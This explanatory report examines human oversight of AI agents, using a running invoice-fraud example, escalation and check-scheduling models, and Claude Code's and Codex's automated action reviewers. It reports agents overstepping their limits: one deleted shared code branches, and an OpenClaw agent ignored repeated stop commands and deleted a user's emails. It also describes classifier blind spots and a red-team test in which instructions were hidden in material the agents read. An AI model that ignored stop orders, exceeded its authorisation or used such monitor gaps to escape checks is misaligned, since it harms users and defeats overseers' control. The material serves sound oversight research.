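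Deliberate friction also mostly interrupts safe actions. If one invoice in 5,000 is fraudulent, a forcing step on every payment interrupts 4,999 harmless payments for each fraudulent one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest limiting the strictest steps to the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The people who checked an AI system's marking in a study by Faas and colleagues would probably agree. Rather than check every answer, they preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes and make sure that borderline cases were fair.

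Adding friction to doubtful cases works only if something can identify them. Nothing flags a silent defect, so a supervisor is as likely to miss it as before.

### One forcing step for invoice 137

The finance manager's payment software now holds any payment where the invoice and the register list different bank accounts, which gives her one good way to pick out doubtful payments. When it holds invoice 137, the agent emails the supplier to ask about the difference. The fraudster, who controls the supplier's email, replies that the company has changed banks, and the agent recommends approval. If the manager reads that recommendation first, she has a neat explanation for the mismatch and may well accept it.

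The interface could instead show her the two account numbers and hide the recommendation until she has answered the question "How could you confirm the new account without relying on the supplier's email?" She writes that she could phone the number in the register. The payment stays on hold until she has recorded whom she spoke to. When she calls, the supplier's bookkeeper tells her they haven't changed banks.

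Suppose the software holds two payments a week, because another supplier really has moved its account. If the question takes a minute and the call takes four, the step takes the manager ten minutes a week, which costs €10 at €1 a minute. With one fraudulent invoice in 5,000 and a typical payment of €18,400, the average fraud loss on the week's 60 payments is about €220. The step pays for itself if it raises her chance of stopping a fraud by about five percentage points. Forcing improved people's answers by 19 points when the AI system was wrong about a meal. That figure can't be applied directly to invoices, but five points doesn't seem too much to hope for.

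Answering the same question about all 60 payments would take her an hour, before she made any calls. To be worth that time, the question would have to raise her chance of stopping a fraud by about 27 percentage points. She would also have to explain how to confirm a change for 58 payments that had no change to confirm.

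## Choosing which decisions reach a person

The finance manager can spend five minutes on a payment that might be fraudulent, but not on every payment. If she has half an hour a week to supervise an invoice run of 60 payments, she has an average of 30 seconds for each, which is enough to compare two numbers but not to phone a supplier. If software compares the numbers and passes her only the two payments where they differ, she can spend five minutes on each and still have 20 minutes for other checks.

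A supervisor has limited attention, and whatever she gives to one decision is unavailable for the next. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that supervising continuously running agents is mainly a matter of allocating attention, since a person can follow one agent closely but not hundreds. *Escalation* means passing a decision from the agent or an automated check to a person. A good escalation rule weighs the attention an interruption would take from the supervisor against the harm the agent could do by going ahead alone.

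### Stakes, reversibility and uncertainty

The earlier rule for when a check is worth making also suggests which decisions to escalate, based on three factors. The *stakes* are the loss if the action is wrong. *Reversibility* is how much of that loss the supervisor could recover afterwards. *Uncertainty* is how likely the action is to be wrong or not what she wanted.

| Action in the invoice run | Stakes | Can she undo it? | Uncertainty | Sensible treatment |
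|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the weekly summary | Low | Yes | Low | Let it run |
| Correct a postal address in the register | Moderate | Yes, if the software keeps the old one | Moderate | Let it run and list it for later review |
| Pay €300 to the account in the register | Low | Probably not | Low | Let it run |
| Pay €18,400 to an account that isn't in the register | High | Probably not | High | Hold it and ask her |

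None of these criteria is enough alone. All 60 payments are hard to reverse, so a rule based only on reversibility would send her every one. Low stakes can also mislead, because small mistakes add up: an agent that makes the same €300 mistake 50 times has lost €15,000. Uncertainty is the most useful criterion for separating one payment from another, but the agent's own confidence is a poor measure of it. The agent had no doubts about invoice 137, but it hadn't consulted the register, which contained the reason for doubt.

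People also disagree about what is risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) had a language model play three reviewers and label 125 actions that a coding agent might take. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for real ones, but real colleagues probably disagree too. Whoever sets the threshold for escalation is therefore choosing how much risk to accept, and an employer should make that choice deliberately rather than leave it to a product's default settings.

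### How often to stop and check

In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so when a person checks matters as well as what they check. *When Should Users Check?* presents a model that places checks to minimise a task's total time. The model is based on how eight people dealt with agents' errors. They usually looked at the result, searched the steps from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

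Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step *i* is correct, and the agent will next stop for a check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*D* + *F* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and

- *C* is the time the user takes to check the result at step *j*
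- *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end, if she makes all later checks at the best points
- *D* is the time she takes to inspect each step from *i* + 1 to *m* and find the mistake
- *F* is the time she takes to explain the correction
- *R* is the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*.

The probabilities come from the agent's reliability at each step. An agent that gets 91% of its steps right completes 12 in a row without error only 32% of the time. Software starts at the last step, where the user always checks, and works backwards to find the best next stopping point from each earlier step. The stopping points are further apart when checks are slow and closer together when repairs are slow. In a simulated task of 16 steps, the model's schedule had the user check after almost every step when the agent got 70% or fewer of them right, but only at the end when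 it got 99% right.

The researchers tested the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with the recommended checks and once with a single check at the end. The recommended checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors, where the checks saved about 29% of the time. They saved about 2% when the error came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late.

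This is good evidence for checking early in a task where mistakes spread. If the agent has misunderstood which invoices are due this week, the manager saves time by checking the first ten before the agent continues. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because participants compared it only with a single check at the end. A simple rule such as "stop after every fourth step" might have done as well. Also, six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, far more than a good agent would produce.

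The model is less suitable for invoice 137. It assumes that an error spoils the later steps, but a payment to the wrong account leaves the other 59 unaffected. It also assumes that users who check a wrong result will recognise it, but people given code with silent defects often missed them. Because it counts only time, the model's best option for a very reliable agent is to check at the end, when the money has gone. The researchers themselves suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

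### When more escalation makes oversight worse

The confirmation model also treats a user's fiftieth check as being as good as her first. Turan drops this assumption and simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of actions already reviewed and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue begins. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews, and 20% from 65 reviews onwards.

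A language model scored the 125 actions for risk, and the simulation escalated every action that scored above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous actions past the filter but gives the reviewer more to read. More escalation therefore helps at first, but does harm once the reviewer's extra mistakes outweigh the benefit of the filter missing fewer dangerous actions.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
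|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation involved no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the pattern follows from the assumption about fatigue, so the table isn't evidence of how people behave. The real decline may be slower, and breaks may reverse it. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers also showed that real reviewers start much lower than 100%.

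The 64% figure is also a poor target. Turan chose mostly hard cases and judged that 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or should never run. The best share is probably far smaller in ordinary work, where nearly every action is safe. The simulation is more useful for showing how designers can choose a bad filter if they assume reviewers never tire. When Turan ignored fatigue and counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a needless interruption, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything, which would exhaust a real reviewer.

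### How many agents one person can run

Some supervisors divide their attention among several agents. *Fan-out* is the number that one person can run at once, a measure first developed for robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it as

fan-out = (time the agent can work alone + attention it then needs) ÷ attention it needs

If a coding agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the cycle takes 15 minutes and fan-out is 15 ÷ 3 = 5. The supervisor can attend to five agents in turn and return to the first when it next needs attention.

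Olsen and Wood tested a close variant of this equation in *Fan-out* (2004). They gave people 18 simulated robots each and had them race to find targets in a maze. People kept about 1.5 robots moving on average when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around. With planning robots and fewer obstacles, the average rose to 9.1.

The equation tends to overestimate fan-out, because each extra agent increases the time the supervisor needs for the others. She has to work out which agent needs her and remember what it was doing. If this adds a minute to each visit, the cycle takes 16 minutes, four of which need her attention, and fan-out falls from five to four.

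A more serious difficulty is telling when an agent is making progress. Olsen and Wood's robots always got closer to their goals when they moved, and stopped visibly when stuck, but an agent paying the wrong accounts looks as busy as one paying the right ones. If answering an agent's questions takes three minutes and a proper review takes another six, the supervisor can keep five agents busy but can properly supervise only two, because each agent then needs 9 minutes of attention in every 21 (21 ÷ 9 is about 2.3).

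*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between running agents and controlling them. The researchers interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once, eight of whom usually ran three. Some had missed an agent that was waiting for input or lost track of which session was doing what. The researchers then built a tool that plans the tasks, keeps a log for each agent, and shows which agents need attention.

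In a trial with 16 developers, the tool raised the rate at which they completed short coding tasks by 63%. At their busiest, they supervised an average of one more agent than without it. They did not rate themselves as significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents, though the trial was small enough to miss a modest improvement. Showing which agent is waiting only helps developers decide where to look, and Long and colleagues recommend also giving them quick access to the evidence they need to judge the work.

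### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, the automated check that has replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts, is the most widely documented attempt to choose which decisions reach a person. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many actions skip the check because they are harmless or easy to undo. For example, the agent can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project, where version control lets the user restore earlier versions.

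Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length about anything it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and prevents hidden instructions in a web page from reaching the classifier. It also removes useful evidence: for the payment of invoice 137, a classifier of this kind would receive the account number but neither the invoice nor the register.

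The default rules block four broad groups of actions:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by turning off logs
- crossing a boundary of trust, such as running code from an unknown source or using passwords the agent happened to find
- skipping a review or affecting other people's work, for example by releasing software to customers.

The classifier also checks whether the user asked for the action. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a codebase), and the agent started deleting branches from the shared server. Auto mode is designed to block such deletions because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

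After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, so most blocks don't interrupt anyone. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 actions to produce twenty wrong blocks, so a session that reaches twenty sooner probably deserves a person's attention, even if the cause is a badly configured setting.

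Some restrictions don't depend on the classifier's output. According to Anthropic's settings guide, Claude Code applies a user's "deny" and "ask" rules first, so it still blocks forbidden actions and prompts the user when a rule requires it. Auto mode is also designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The manager's rule about mismatched account numbers works the same way, since the payment software holds the money regardless of the output of the agent or another model.

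The classifier is less reliable when it has to interpret what the user wanted. The early version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns against treating that as the rate in ordinary use.

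### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had requested the harmful action. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

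These percentages don't show how often either mode leads to harm, because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 12. If they flagged 190 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those flagged would be seriously harmful. If they flagged 500 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked actions attract flags, the share would be 2.4%. The two modes would then be equally dangerous despite the gap in the published figures.

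Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks every action himself when working on production infrastructure, the systems customers rely on. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval prevents some of it. Other differences could favour manual approval. For instance, auto mode sessions may run longer and so have more chances to go wrong.

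The comparison is evidence against the idea that replacing manual approval with auto mode must greatly increase serious harm. To show that auto mode reduces harm, Anthropic would need to randomly assign similar work to the two modes and count harmful actions across all sessions.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar check for Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. When Codex requests an action outside those limits, a second agent approves or denies the request in place of the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The limits themselves stay the same, according to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*.

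Both products let routine work proceed and review the exceptions, but they define an exception differently. Codex asks for a review when an action would leave the sandbox, while Claude Code sends most shell commands to its classifier, wherever they act. Both also limit how long an agent can keep making requests after refusals. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "circuit breaker" in Codex that guards against endless loops of denied requests. An earlier guide by Vaughan reports that requests for additional permissions always go to the user, so the reviewing agent can't expand its own powers.

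OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of the requests it receives. That rate is as ambiguous as the 97% rate at which Claude Code users approve prompts.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs provides a direct but narrow comparison. The testers hid malicious instructions in material the agents read, making ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios.

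| | Attacks that succeeded without an approval check | Attacks that succeeded with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code did better overall, but mostly because the Claude models resisted the attacks without help. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, while Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test therefore can't show which check is better. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review afterwards. Besides hidden instructions, a check has to catch an agent's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files.

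### Two dangerous actions among 200

A filter could make a person's review more useful by choosing which actions she sees. In an invented example, an agent takes 200 actions, two of them dangerous. A person who reviews all 200 grows careless and catches 10% of the dangerous ones. If a filter instead escalates 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones, she has about 12 to review, and roughly one in six is dangerous. Because she has fewer actions to read and more of them are dangerous, she catches 60% of the dangerous ones she sees. The filter and the reviewer together stop 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the dangerous actions.

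| Arrangement | Actions she reviews | Share of dangers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| She reviews everything | 200 | 10% |
| The filter escalates, and she catches 60% | About 12 | 54% |
| The filter escalates, but she still catches only 10% | About 12 | 9% |
| The filter blocks everything it flags | 0 | 90% |

The filter helps only if it makes her review better. Otherwise she stops slightly fewer dangerous actions than before, because she never sees the 10% that the filter misses. Her reviewing could plausibly improve, since people are better at finding things that aren't rare. But a shorter list may not be enough, as it wasn't in Yan's experiment with permission prompts. Each escalated action also has to come with the evidence she needs to judge it.

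Blocking every action the filter flags would stop 90% of the dangers in the last row, whereas asking the reviewer lets some of them through. But it would also block about ten safe actions. This may do little harm with a coding agent, which can usually find another route. For the finance manager, it could mean ten suppliers paid late. It makes sense to block actions that are almost never legitimate, such as publishing the company's passwords, and to escalate those that often are, such as paying a supplier who has changed banks.

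The manager also needs a way to find errors that the filter misses, because otherwise she would not notice if it missed a whole category of them. She could spend part of her half-hour each week checking five randomly chosen payments that the filter let through. If 1% of those payments are wrong and she recognises every error she sees, she has about a 5% chance of finding one in any week, but about a 92% chance over 50 weeks.

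### Replacing judgement or making room for it

Wang and colleagues argue that automated review can't replace people, because only the user knows what she wants. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves many permissions unstated, and a better model can't recover information that nobody gave it. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate a model that checks it. Wang and colleagues still see automated filters as a useful complement to human review. The filters can handle clearly safe and clearly dangerous actions, while people make the decisions that depend on their intentions.

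They supported this with an April 2026 survey in which none of 21 agent products used a model to judge whether actions matched the user's intent. Auto mode and Auto-review now do, so the survey is out of date. But the argument about missing information is still strong, and Anthropic's own tests support it, because the classifier's typical mistake was to misjudge what the user had agreed to.

The case for replacing human approval with a classifier is strongest when people were exercising little judgement. Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands that an imperfect classifier easily did better. A person who clicks "approve" without reading adds no information about what she intends, so removing the click loses very little. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who examine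 every action carefully. It has made auto mode the default but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Some of Anthropic's customers make similar choices about which decisions to review themselves. In Vorwerck's account, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but personally checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they aren't typical, but they show that the same person can delegate routine approvals and keep the important ones.

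It is less certain that people will spend the attention they save on harder decisions. The Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once, and the developers who used ParallelPilot took on more agents. Producing more may be a good use of the time, but it doesn't improve oversight. A filter that seems reliable could also make people complacent about whatever it lets through. If the finance manager's employer wants better oversight, it should let her keep the half-hour even after the filter cuts her list from 60 payments to two.

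## Intervening when the agent goes wrong

Suppose the manager keeps her half-hour and spends some of it watching the run. After 20 of the 60 payments, she sees that the agent has paid a haulier twice. *Intervention* is a supervisor's act of stopping, correcting or redirecting an agent, or reversing what it has done. The manager's intervention has four stages.

1. *Noticing*: she sees the second payment.
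2. *Recognising*: she realises that it needs her judgement and doesn't mistake it for an ordinary instalment.
3. *Choosing*: she decides what to do, such as stopping the run or phoning the bank.
4. *Acting in time*: she does it before the money has gone, or at least before the agent pays anyone else twice.

A supervisor who gets through each of the four stages 80% of the time succeeds only 41% of the time overall. A better stop button improves only the last stage, and many supervisors never get that far. In the coding experiment with silent defects, most failures happened before anyone tried to repair the code.

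Preventing a bad action is different from correcting one that is under way. If the plan forbids paying a haulier's invoice twice, the manager has no duplicate payment to catch. But the rule doesn't make her better at spotting an overpayment. An interface can therefore reduce the number of errors without helping people deal with the ones that remain.

### Four strategies on live websites

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, found roughly this pattern among 48 participants working on live websites. They describe an oversight strategy by how it divides the work between person and agent and how closely it involves the person. They compared four, whose names indicate the main idea of each:

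- *risk-gated* oversight, which brings the person in at risky steps
- *action confirmation*, which asks her to approve what the agent is about to do
- *supervisory co-execution*, in which she shares in carrying out the task while supervising it
- *structurally enriched* oversight, which gives her more structure for following the work.

The oversight strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered a problematic action than on whether they could correct one once it was visible. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but successful intervention during the run did not improve as much. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and the strategies differed most clearly in how much people trusted the agent.

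This is better evidence for joint planning than the earlier experiment in which people often spoiled good plans, because it comes from live websites. It also means the manager shouldn't rely on having worked on the plan to help her with errors the plan doesn't prevent.

Chen and colleagues suggest that, besides having a control, people needed to see while the agent was working that a risky moment called for their judgement. This is the recognising stage. It fails with a browser agent partly because the agent agrees to share someone's personal data with the same kind of click it uses to choose a delivery date. A person who has approved the plan may also assume that she has already settled each step.

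The result on correction needs careful interpretation because supervisors had different problems to correct under each strategy. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks without a plan and 40 go wrong, half in obvious ways and half in subtle ones. If supervisors correct 80% of the obvious problems and 20% of the subtle ones, they correct 20 of the 40, or 50%. Now suppose planning prevents 15 of the obvious problems and none of the subtle ones. Equally skilled supervisors would correct 8 of the remaining 25, or 32%. They would seem worse at intervening, even though uncorrected problems had fallen from 20 to 17.

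A fairer comparison would give everyone the same problems or count the uncorrected problems across all tasks.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

An earlier study did give everyone the same problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built imitation shopping, social media and video sites for 16 tasks. Each site contained one *dark pattern*, a design that manipulates people into something they may not want. Twenty-two participants did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The supervision was simulated. Participants watched a recording of the agent, which they could pause, let play to show approval or skip to show disagreement.

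People avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising, across the 16 tasks. They did better when supervising on ten tasks, the same on four and worse on two. The paper's text reports 14 improvements, apparently by including the ties.

Much of this success may be due to the agent. When the researchers ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations, so on those tasks a supervisor could probably do well by letting the recording play. On the other five, it stopped to ask the user, so those tasks are a better test of human judgement.

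| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| A false impression that the user must register | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so the smaller differences mean little. The gains in the first two rows are large enough to take seriously.

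Participants nearly always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it. Otherwise, they mostly accepted what it did until something unexpected happened, such as the agent skipping the terms and conditions. Then they often ended the task, so they could avoid a manipulation without identifying it. That caution is useful, but it has a drawback that the avoidance rates don't measure. A manager who abandoned the invoice run whenever something looked odd would stop the fraud but pay many suppliers late.

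Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. That difference could be due to chance, but their comments also suggest they noticed less when supervising. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight said they often missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and its screen. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

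The registration task shows how a risky step can pass as routine. One participant explained that some websites require an account before anyone can post, but this one didn't. People working alone did better when the outcome visibly differed from what they wanted. When a site slipped an extra item into the shopping cart, 70% noticed and corrected it. An interface could make such a mismatch visible by showing "one ordered, two in cart", so the supervisor wouldn't have to judge whether the page is deceptive.

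Participants watched a recording, so Tang and colleagues could test whether people would object, but not whether they could redirect the agent or repair its work. Research on driving covers these later stages in more depth.

### What drivers do after a warning

A conditionally automated car drives itself until it reaches a situation it can't handle, then asks the driver to take over. The alert reduces how much the driver has to notice, but the driver still has to understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how quickly and how well drivers take over.

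Takeover time is the time between the request to take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis covering 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest, so a warning timed for the average driver will leave some people without enough time.

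A fast response isn't necessarily a good one. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment by Sanghavi et al. in which drivers reacted fastest when given three seconds' warning, but most safely and with the least strain when given seven. Other researchers found the best overall reactions at six seconds, and the best situation awareness with warnings of 16 to 30 seconds. The paper also cites several studies in which reaction time alone was a poor guide to takeover quality.

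Liang and colleagues' review describes an inverted U in which results improve as drivers get more time than they need, then worsen when the warning comes far too early. Drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. The review proposes predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer, though this still needs testing.

The evidence on warning time is weaker than this curve suggests. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, pooled 51 experiments and found only weak evidence that shorter warnings made takeovers worse. They were more confident that takeovers were worse when drivers were doing something else, particularly something that drew on the same mental or physical resources as driving. Displays that gave drivers information during the takeover did not affect how well they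 took over.

By contrast, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* reports that head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view, shortened takeover time by 14.8%, and that takeover alerts shortened it by 64.7%. These results needn't conflict with Weaver and DeLucia's, because a display can speed up a driver's response without improving it.

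An agent can usually stop and wait, so a designer rarely has to impose a deadline of a few seconds. A message such as "Paying in five seconds unless you cancel" would rush the finance manager when she needs time to compare two account numbers. She also has time to read an explanation, which a driver may not have, so the disappointing results for displays may not apply to her. The warning should still come close enough to the decision that she can see why it matters.

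None of this helps when the system gives no warning. The drivers on the Swedish test track received no takeover request before they reached the obstacle, and an agent that pays the wrong account doesn't alert its supervisor first either.

### How often Claude Code users interrupt

If an agent sends no warning, the supervisor has to decide for herself when to step in. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users switched off manual approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupted 5% of turns (stretches of the agent's work between prompts), or one interruption in every five typical sessions, while experienced users interrupted 9%, or one in about every three sessions.

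Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy: newcomers check actions beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but part of the change may not reflect better monitoring. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which require more correction. The Decoder played down the increase, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

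People's reasons for interrupting are more informative than the total. A model classified 500,000 interruptions, and these were the most common reasons:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
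| The requirements had changed | 5% |

Experienced users step in to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns, if they interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they intervened when agents misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than requested. A developer following the work can often see such problems, but she has much less reason to interrupt when the agent does the right thing and gets one detail wrong.

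Claude Code also stops on its own. On complex tasks, it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and in another 13% of cases it stops to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These questions alert the user when a decision is needed, but they can't reveal an error the agent hasn't detected. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

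The data predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making automated checks the default. Many new users no longer start by approving each action, so the difference between newcomers and experienced users may now be smaller.

### A stop command that failed

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini in her home, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She was messaging it from her phone and told it not to act until she said so. Willison reproduced her account of what followed.

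The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of its record to make room for more. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction in the process. It then started issuing commands to clear out old emails.

Yue's screenshots show that she asked at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and repeated the order in capitals at 6:03. The agent carried on. She ran to the computer and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, could stop it only by killing all the processes on the machine. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only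 an attempt to delete emails.

Yue noticed the problem, recognised it and chose a sensible response. She failed only at the last stage, because her stop command was another message for the agent to interpret. Sterz and colleagues would call such a command a pseudo-option. Killing the processes worked because it acted on the computer and did not depend on the agent's cooperation.

Her original safeguard, "don't action until I tell you to", had the same weakness because it was also just text that the agent had to remember. If the agent's email permissions had let it read messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done little harm. A button on her phone that cut off its access to the inbox would have been a useful second safeguard.

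The success on the test inbox was also misleading, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The finance manager could make the same mistake by trying her agent on ten invoices and then giving it 200. Before relying on a stop control, she should test it during a long run, from the device she will have with her.

This is one user's account of one incident, so it doesn't show how often stop commands fail. The explanation about compaction is Yue's own. The agent later wrote that it had violated her instruction, but a language model's apology isn't good evidence of what went wrong inside it. Whatever the cause, supervisors need a way to stop an agent that has lost or ignored their instructions.

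### Pause, takeover and undo

Stopping the agent is often only the start of an intervention. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that a person also needs to be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change the plan, pause the work, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. If the agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, the paper calls the exchange "notification rather than control". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that the person needs an independent basis for judgement, and that product documentation can't establish whether people understand or use a control. Yue's case supports that caution, since she knew exactly what she wanted the agent to do but couldn't stop it from her phone.

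Each control deals with a different part of the trouble, and each can leave some of it behind.

| Control | What it could do in the invoice run | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold the payments that the agent hasn't sent | Payments already sent still go through |
| Revoke access | Cut the agent off from the bank, whatever it is doing | The agent may leave a group of payments half entered |
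| Takeover | Let the manager finish the run by hand | She may not know which suppliers the agent has paid |
| Undo | Restore an altered entry in the supplier register | Payments made using the altered entry remain wrong |
| Recovery | Recall money and repair the consequences | The bank or the recipient may not cooperate |

Pausing is usually the best first response when the manager isn't sure what is wrong, because it does little harm and keeps the problem from growing while she investigates. Yue spent the first minute asking the agent what it was doing, which is a natural reaction, but with a dependable pause button she could have stopped it before asking.

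Taking over requires more of the manager because she has to know where the agent stopped. Developers should therefore give her both control of the browser and a list, compiled from the bank and the register, of completed and unfinished actions.

Undo works only if someone has arranged for it before the error. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as writing drafts, doing dry runs, moving files to a recycle bin or working in stages. OpenClaw could have moved Yue's emails to a folder for her to review. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automated check now looks for unsaved changes in a project before the agent runs a command that could discard them. The check identifies when undo is about to become impossible, but it doesn't restore anything.

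Developers seem to want such protection. Wu and colleagues asked what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses, developers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. These are stated wishes, so they don't show that the developers would use an undo feature well.

Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it. Suppose the payment software holds each payment before releasing it, and the manager checks the list once an hour. If the hold lasts ten minutes, she will see only about one payment in six before it leaves. If it lasts an hour, she will see every payment in time, though she still has to recognise a bad one. Most suppliers won't mind waiting an hour, but an agent booking the last seat on a flight couldn't wait that long.

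### Recovering after the harm

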